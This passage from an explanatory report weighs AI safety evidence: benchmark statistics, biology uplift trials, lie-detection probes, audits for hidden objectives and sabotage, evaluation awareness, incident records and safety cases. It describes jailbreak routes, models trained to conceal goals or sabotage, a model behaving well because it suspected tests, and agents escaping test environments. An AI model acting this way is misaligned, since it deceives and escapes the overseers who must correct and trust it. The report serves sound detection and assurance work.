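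1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If the company's 520 prompts came from 20 templates, each group has 26. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.5, and the effective sample size is 520 / 3.5, or about 149.

Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation. With 149 in the likelihood formula, a clean result would halve the odds at a harm rate of 1%. Under a beta-binomial model, which represents the groups directly, it would divide them by about 3.5. By either calculation, the benchmark is far weaker evidence than the factor of 14 for independent prompts suggests.

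A report may also count the prompts that led to harmful answers when the reader needs to know how many answers were harmful. Anthropic reported in 2023 that four of 328 test prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

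### Differences between tests and use

A large, well-designed sample can still contain the wrong kind of prompt. Kaur compared benchmarks with ordinary chats and found little resemblance. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it, so a model that refuses the standard wording may comply with another. Kaur recommends reporting how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families of attack missing from the test set.

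Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as changes to the prompt. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three AI agents play a game in which they had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agents were eliminated. Chen tested seven models under five rules. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule for one model could be among the worst for another.

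In a one-round version of the game with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, naming the agent that would bear the loss raised the rate at which the group sacrificed that agent from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were the same. The game is artificial, and nobody should expect changes of the same size in a real product. But the result is a good reason to test the whole system that customers will use, including its instructions, and to test it again when the instructions change.

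Testers can also fail to bring out abilities that a model has, which is called weak elicitation. A low score then partly reflects how well the testers did. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's abilities, when it does well on written questions but is little help to a person doing the work.

### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Its result is more relevant to a company assessing weapons risk than a benchmark score, because it reflects people's mistakes and the practical obstacles they face. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main name for such studies because the word doesn't specify who takes part or what the comparison is.

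*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no one to help them. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each person was in.

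| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

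The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models seem to have helped somewhat, though much less than their benchmark scores suggested. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

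One possible explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that bad advice was also to blame. The researchers examined the transcripts and lab notebooks for the molecular-cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right DNA fragments, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. That rate should have been lower if lack of manual skill had been the main obstacle.

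Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so a company should not use the 2025 result to clear a 2026 model. The trial might understate how much even the 2025 models can help, because people may learn to use them better over time. For example, METR reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although it isn't known whether uploading one would have helped.

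Some trials ask people to write plans instead of carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers had decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale.

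The model gave expert-level instruction in all four areas, but it improved the plans enough to exceed the threshold only in the radiological one. Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, and a repeat test found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is a good example of a test result changing a release. However, Gupta and colleagues relied on experts' estimates of whether a plan would work, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when people carry out a plan.

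The Active Site controlled trial cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. Developers would sometimes release a model before the relevant trial had finished, so METR limits the proposal to reversible releases and to risks that are tolerable in the meantime.

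Recruiting people for the group without AI is also getting harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many software developers refused to join a trial if they might have to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit.

A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant AI and randomly assigned which model they used. People using Claude Fable 5 performed as well after about 4.4 hours as people using Claude Opus 4.6 did after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures only the difference between the two models, so a small difference is not reassuring if the older model already gives dangerous help.

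### Limits of the calculation

Kaur had to assume the harm rates in these calculations because developers publish few measurements. The exact figures could be wrong, but a benchmark of 520 prompts would still be informative at a harm rate near 1% and almost useless near 0.01%. The success rates for red-team campaigns are illustrative, and no published exercise has yet provided a matching pair of rates. The formulas also assume that trials are approximately independent, and the correction for grouped prompts accounts only for known dependence.

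Kaur works out the ceiling in full only for benchmarks. Uplift trials and interpretability findings would need their own calculations, and Kaur does not settle how to add up the ceilings of different kinds of evidence.

### What a report has to contain

Most developers don't publish enough for anyone else to do these calculations. In nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of failures and trials. No report described how strongly the results were correlated. Breaking results down by type of harm leaves fewer trials for each type, so each figure also needs a margin of error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds each system's results for individual hazards until it can provide margins of error.

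Kaur proposes a template that a developer would complete for each type of harm. The table below fills in its main items for the example company's benchmark, along with the instructions given to the red team or testers and the judge's error rates. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption.

| Item | Entry for the clean benchmark |
|---|---|
| Type of harm and who might cause it | Usable help with attacking infrastructure, requested by an ordinary customer |
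| Method, instructions and tools | Fixed prompts, one answer to each, no tools |
| Number of trials and what counts as one | 520 prompts, written from 20 templates |
| Failures, counted in the same unit | 0 |
| Correlation and effective sample size | 0.1 within each template; about 149 |
| 95% upper bound on the harm rate | 0.6% if prompts are independent; about 1.2% with the correlation |
| Judge's error rates | Not measured |
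| Detection rate on a positive control | Not measured |
| Rate of failures on acceptable models | Not measured |
| Harm rates compared, and likelihood ratio | 1% against 0.5%; about 0.28 with the correlation |
| Differences from real use | No long conversations, other languages or connected tools |
| Claim that the result supports | The harm rate for single requests like these is probably below 1.2% |

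## Weighing interpretability findings, developer audits and incident records

The calculation for red-team results also works for a probe. The example company needs to know how often its probe raises an alarm when a model is being deceptive (the hit rate) and how often it does so when a model is honest (the false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a clean reading, the ratio is

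(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

A probe's alarms can be strong evidence even if its clean readings are weak. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined an earlier probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After correcting a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, they found that it caught 73.2%. An alarm still multiplies the odds of a lie by 73 instead of 96, but a clean reading divides them by only 3.7 instead of 25. A company that wants to release a model usually relies on clean readings, so it should care most about how many lies the probe misses.

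Researchers often summarise a probe by its area under the curve, but a probe with a high score can still miss many cases. The main probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs with 2% false alarms allowed, and 18.9% with 1% allowed. At the 1% setting, a clean reading has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.81, so it is about as weak as the example company's clean benchmark.

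A 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten alarms over 1,000 honest answers. The company should therefore run the same questions on models it trusts and compare the number of alarms.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A company can also ask people to search a model for faults without telling them what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing the task well, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

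The experiment shows that people with enough access can find a concealed objective. It doesn't show that they needed interpretability, because the successful teams also had training data. The experiment was also small. All three teams with full access succeeded, but that would happen one time in 20 even if such teams succeeded only 37% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). One team's failure with messages alone is even weaker evidence about what other teams could do with the same access. Still, a report that outside experts found no hidden objective is weak evidence that none exists unless it states what access they had.

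*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger version with 56 models and an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the model not to confess. The agent could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It could then guess the behaviour up to ten times, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

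The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target model to continue. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Some tools also produced false leads. For example, when the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

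The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, an audit that found nothing would divide the odds of a hidden behaviour by only 2.1 for the easiest type and 1.3 for the hardest. Nobody knows which type a real fault would resemble. AuditBench also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

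An internal finding is often most useful as a lead. Some of the models were biased against AI regulation, and on one version the agent discovered this by chatting in only one of 16 runs. The researchers then gave the agent a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Some of these concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and identified the bias in eight of 16 runs. The agent then also had the model's answers as evidence, and these are easier to interpret than internal activity.

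In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the alignment audit that Anthropic runs before a release. An auditor had two hours to work out which of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Three had been, and the auditor classified all five correctly, including the two that had not been trained to do so. The auditor had help from an automated agent, which had generated about 2,100 test transcripts.

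The agent's report and scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but its summaries and average scores obscured this evidence. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, which is a practical reason to look at the worst results as well as the average. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the experiment supports only the claim that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly.

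### Suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness

Interpretability can also help a company find out whether its other tests are misleading. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems able to get away with it. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment to check whether the model behaved well because it treated the scenarios as tests.

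The researchers picked 14 patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction, fakery or testing. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder. For the other four, they subtracted the model's activity on one statement from its activity on a contrasting one, such as a statement that a scenario is fictional and a statement that it is real. They then suppressed these patterns while the model worked through the same scenarios, and repeated the experiment on two other sets:

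| Scenarios | Normal model mentions a test | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehaves with a pattern suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Suppressing ten random patterns with the same strength caused no misbehaviour in the honeypots, so the increase was probably not a side effect of disrupting the model.

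The model did not misbehave in any of 100 honeypots, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3% on its rate of misbehaviour. With one pattern suppressed, the rate was about 9%. The 3% bound may therefore apply only when the model suspects a test, and a cautious company would plan for a rate closer to 9% than to zero.

The 9% figure may be too high, because it was the largest of 14 results and most of the others were between 0% and 5%. The researchers also chose the strength of the suppression to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. A pattern might represent ethical behaviour as well as testing, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the contrasting statements didn't mention good or bad behaviour. It concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that the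 model had also improved in other ways.

Later models still have this problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested. Declining was better than issuing a clean report, which a company could have counted as evidence of safety.

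### How well probes detect a hidden goal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report some of the year's best error rates in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on eight models, each of which had a planted goal and denied having it.

One of these models recommended renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when it was told that the user was an enterprise customer. Under that instruction, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 47 and a clean reading a ratio of 0.06. If a company initially thought there was a 20% chance that its model had such a goal, an alarm would raise that estimate to 92% and a clean reading would lower it to about 1.5%.

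When the model's instructions placed the user on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the false denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. Both ratios are then 1, so a 20% suspicion stays at 20%. The researchers had trained the model to behave normally with free users, and they suggest that in this role it may not "believe" it has a hidden goal, so the probe has no lie to detect. A clean reading is therefore informative only if the testers happened to recreate the conditions that activate the goal, and with a real model they wouldn't know those conditions.

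Results for the other models varied. The probe's area under the curve was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, including the Bird Labs model, but only 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This did about as well overall, with a median area of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

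Cooney and colleagues had tested older detectors and got worse results. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers told models to lie. Those scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven types of these trained models and got better results, using more training data and more complex probes. Error rates measured for one probe therefore shouldn't be used to judge another.

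### Planted faults and natural ones

To measure a detector's hit rate, researchers need models they know are deceptive, and so far they have had to make these models themselves. Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no real examples of the case people worry about most, a highly capable model with bad aims of its own. A detector that works on planted faults could miss faults that arise naturally.

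Researchers usually plant a fault in a model by briefly training it further on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely and be harder to identify.

The choice of planted faults is also biased towards detectable ones. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues did this by reading the models' written reasoning. A model whose reasoning never revealed the lie would not have qualified for the experiment, although a company would most want a probe to catch that kind of model.

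A test can also make a lie probe look worse than it is. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give the answer automatically, and in either case the probe should not flag the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is partly why their probe did badly on the model that underperformed at maths. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the probe's area under the curve rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

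A company can reduce the problem by planting faults in several ways and holding one kind back until the detector is finished. The detection rate on that kind is a better guide to how well the detector will find unfamiliar faults than the rate on the kinds engineers used for tuning. It is still safer to treat this rate as an upper limit when deciding how much weight to give a clean reading.

### What an audit of the developer supports

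An audit of the developer mostly affects how much weight the other evidence deserves. It can support the claims that the company ran its tests as described, on the right version of the model, and that someone would notice and fix a fault. It can't show that the model is safe, just as a vehicle maker's safety management certificate doesn't show that its cars avoid cyclists.

For a red team that breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, as before, but only if the company ran the exercise properly. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that it didn't, perhaps because the red team received an older version of the model, and that a botched exercise always finds nothing. The ratio becomes

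(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.30.

If an audit reduces the chance of a botched exercise to 2%, the ratio falls to 0.13, so the clean result divides the odds of unacceptable risk by 7.6 instead of 3.3. Even a perfect audit couldn't raise that factor above 9, because the red team would still miss one unacceptable model in ten.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirmation and robustness among the three main functions of outside assessments. For confirmation, outsiders check the developer's methods and reasoning and may repeat some of its tests. For robustness, they use independent methods. Repeating the developer's tests can expose mistakes in how they were run, but independent methods are more likely to find a danger that those tests would always miss.

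METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Its more useful finding was that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, which readers would miss if they knew only that METR agreed with the conclusion.

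METR published this review in May, too late to influence the original release. METR was more favourable about another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. After seeing an unredacted version, it concluded in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's assessors had access to the companies' most capable internal models and information about how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. This conclusion depends on how the companies monitor their own agents, so tests of a released model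 could not have supported it.

Such access is still unusual. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposed four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below, and recommended the first as a baseline for frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

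A genuine certificate can also cover the wrong things. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI risk standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for one purpose. A company might meet such a standard without being able to tell whether a general-purpose model is hiding its abilities.

Auditors need checking too, because they may not notice a false answer if they rely on what the developer tells them. The developer or a regulator could plant a few errors in the audit file and count how many the auditors find, or a second auditor could recalculate some results from the original logs. Logs can also reveal missing safeguards, such as the bioweapon classifiers that Anthropic had left off for its contractors.

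### What incident records leave out

Incident records describe real events, but they usually omit how much people used the model. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for one model and three for another. If people had two billion conversations with the first and 100 million with the second, the second has the higher rate, at 30 incidents per billion conversations compared with six for the first.

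Public databases lack these denominators. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting them from the organisations that use the systems, along with records of near misses (failures caught in time). Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while practices in other fields vary widely.

Many incidents also never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages at which an incident can drop out. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and count it as relevant. If half of the less visible incidents passed each stage, 1.6% would reach the database (0.5⁶). If 70% of the public, dramatic ones passed each stage, almost 12% would. The dramatic failures could therefore appear more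 than seven times as often as equally common but less visible ones.

Under-reporting also weakens a clean record. If a million conversations produce no incident reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three incidents per million conversations when every incident gets reported, but 60 per million when only 5% do.

Incident databases miss some kinds of incidents more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. A low database count is therefore especially poor evidence that a model does not cause such harms.

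Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase when AI gets more public attention, but individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A company's own count can rise because it has started monitoring more closely. If a company doubles its monitoring and then records 50% more incidents, its model may have become safer.

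Even a well-documented harm can be hard to trace to a particular model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public incident databases don't contain activity logs, system details or information about the tools the system used. Many products also run on another company's model. The main analysis in *Whose Risks Count?* linked each incident to the companies that provided and deployed the product, but not to the company that supplied its model. A developer that checked only incidents under its own name could miss failures of its model in other companies' products.

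By the time investigators understand an incident, the developer may have replaced the model involved. The incident is then evidence about the new model only if that model has the same fault. If the developer kept the logs, the instructions and a record of the model version, it can check this by recreating the incident with the new model.

### Incidents during internal testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Such incidents are unusually informative for a deployment decision because they can involve the model under review rather than an earlier one. They are also evidence about the developer, whose containment failed. But to estimate how often they occur, outsiders would need to know how many comparable test runs ended without an incident.

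Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked both companies for more information, including on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies as of 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

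It is unclear whether EU law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it applies to events during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. There is a good argument for exempting experiments that stay inside a laboratory, since developers need to study dangerous behaviour somewhere, but it is much weaker once a test affects organisations that never agreed to take part. If the exemption applies, outsiders may have to depend on whatever the companies choose to disclose.

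For each of the five sources of evidence about AI models, a company can run a check that would expose its main error:

| Source | What it can show | Main error | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | How a model behaves on prepared tasks | The tasks differ from real use, or the model recognises the test | Repeat the test with realistic tasks and with signs of evaluation awareness suppressed |
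| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | A weak or narrow search finds nothing | Give the red team a model with a known fault, without telling them |
| Interpretability | Possible causes of behaviour, and where to look for faults | A detector works only on the kinds of fault its makers planted | Test it on a kind of fault kept back during development, and on innocent models |
| Developer audit | That the company ran its tests as described and could handle faults | The auditor relies on the developer's account | Recalculate results from the original logs, and plant known errors in the file |
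| Incident records | That a harm has happened in practice | Missing reports and no measure of use | Compare the database with the deployer's own logs and usage figures |

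## Joining the evidence in a written safety argument

A company that knows how far to trust each source still has to explain why the results together justify a release. A safety case is that explanation, written down so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the armed forces have since adopted them, and UN rules require them for automated driving systems.

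A safety case starts with a top claim about the system and divides it into subclaims, the lowest of which are narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test or document. The argument explains why the subclaims, if true, establish the claim above them. Writers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Without an argument, readers can't tell why that evidence is supposed to be enough.

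### A short safety case for one harm

The company with the water-utility problem might make the top claim that for the next 90 days, this version of the model, with its misuse filter on and conversations capped at ten messages, will not materially help novices disable a water utility's control system.

The safety argument also has to define its terms. For example, it could define a novice as anyone without training in industrial control systems. It could count help as material if it raises the share of novices who complete a simulated attack by more than five percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet.

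The argument is that a novice gets material help only if the model can provide it and the safeguards let it through. The company can therefore support the top claim by showing either that the model can't help enough or that the safeguards work:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** no material help to novices | Either A or B, together with C |
| **A:** Even without safeguards, the model gives novices no material help | Evaluation: novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the unfiltered model and some with only the internet |
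| **B:** The safeguards keep such help from novices | B1, B2 and B3 |
| **B1:** The filter blocks straightforward requests | Safeguard test: known dangerous exchanges, in many wordings, sent through the filter |
| **B2:** A persistent novice can't get around the filter and the cap | Red-team exercise under the launch settings |
| **B3:** Staff will find and close new ways around the safeguards before anyone can use them for an attack | Monitoring: drills before launch, then records from real use |
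| **C:** The company tested the same version and settings that it will launch | Developer audit of the test logs |

The company's clean benchmark belongs under B1, but it covers only single requests. The unclear probe reading belongs under A. It is a reason to ask whether the model was really trying during the evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the model can help a novice.

### Subclaims that must all hold, and alternatives

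If the company relies on the safeguards, B1, B2 and B3 must all be true. An excellent filter gives little protection if staff take three months to notice that people have found a way around it. Each subclaim that must be true is another way for the case to fail, so a long list of them is not a sign of strength.

A and B are alternatives, so if the evaluation of novices turns out to be flawed, working safeguards can still support the top claim. The company should state which subclaims are alternatives. Otherwise, a reader might think that a strong result for B1 makes up for a failure of B2.

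The red team's discovery refutes B2 as things stood. It also casts doubt on A, because a model that gives usable instructions may well help novices. If the company caps conversations and the red team fails when it tries again, B2 may hold again, but the case rests on the safeguards alone until someone runs the evaluation with novices.

Two alternative claims provide less protection when the same failure could defeat both. For example, evaluation awareness could make both A and B2 look true. A filter that runs separately from the model is less exposed to this problem than the model's own refusals.

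Testers also need to examine each layer of protection separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of an OpenAI model that rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA-order screening when its outer classifiers were off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused, so a test of the complete product would not have revealed how weak the model's own refusals were. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

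### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. For the water-utility case, they might be:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The red team got usable instructions in a long conversation, so B2 is false | Cap conversations and repeat the exercise |
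| Undermining | A piece of evidence | The model may have recognised the evaluation and given poor advice on purpose | Train a copy to do its best at the task and repeat the evaluation |
| Undercutting | The reasoning | The filter blocks each dangerous conversation, but someone could divide a plan among several accounts | Link related accounts, or accept the remaining risk |

Different kinds of defeater call for different work, so it is useful to know which kind one is. For example, more red-teaming of single accounts would not address a plan divided among several accounts, however many times the red team failed.

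Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) limits arguments to five types of building block, each with conditions that the writer must justify. For example, a writer who splits a claim into parts has to show that the parts cover the whole claim. The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Readers then know to look for weaknesses in the evidence and in the stated conditions.

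This rule exposes a gap in the water-utility case. "The safeguards work" implies "novices get no material help" only if novices can't use the model without the safeguards. If a thief copied the model's parameters and published them, novices could run the model without the filter. The company therefore needs another subclaim, that its security will prevent theft, and evidence for it.

Under Assurance 2.0, writers also construct counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe, to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collected defeaters from published cases and sorted them into types, which reviewers can use as a starting point when they can't think of any themselves. The finished case records every defeater and the response to it. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis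 of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby don't think confidence in a case can be reduced to one measurement.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI. Under its method, the team gathers evidence on each defeater that has been raised and either refutes it or accepts it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and the top claim is unsupported. The paper also proposes a way to prioritize defeaters, since new threats may appear after deployment and the team can't investigate all of them at once.

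A safety case has to allow some doubts to be accepted, because no case can remove all of them, but a company in a hurry could accept every doubt it had no time to refute. It should at least record who accepted each doubt, why, and what discovery would reopen the question. A reviewer can then judge whether the accepted doubts are tolerable together, since several doubts about B2 might each look minor but combine to leave little reason to believe it.

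New defeaters also turn up in audits and maintenance. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that earlier research focused on finding defeaters while writers were preparing a case, and that poor records of defeaters hinder later audits. If the company's engineers want to remove the conversation cap a year from now, they need to be able to find out that it addressed a serious red-team finding.

### How AI safety cases differ from established practice

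Most published safety cases for frontier AI are sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, argue that this literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. They mainly object that it concentrates on the moment of deployment. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one part of the argument. An AI safety case written after training often amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems and didn't find any.

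They also object to dividing the case into separate cases for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They disagree that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Those arguments should matter more for more capable systems, which are more dangerous if handled carelessly.

The criticism is largely right, but aircraft engineers can usually explain why a design choice makes a part stronger, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that some established methods will transfer badly to AI, including formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. The water-utility company could still add evidence from development, for example by showing that it removed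 detailed attack instructions from the training data and that this reduced the model's knowledge of the subject.

Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment (a model that hides its real aims), with controls during development, deployment and later use. The structure is an improvement, but two dangers are not enough to support such a broad claim. The system might cause a catastrophe in some other way, and that possibility is an undercutting defeater. A company would need either a narrower claim or a convincing argument that its list of dangers is complete.

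Another exercise tested whether writing a safety case can improve a decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people. The company wants an AI agent to write the robots' code, and the danger is that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims. The researchers started with an earlier Google DeepMind safety case that covered part of the problem.

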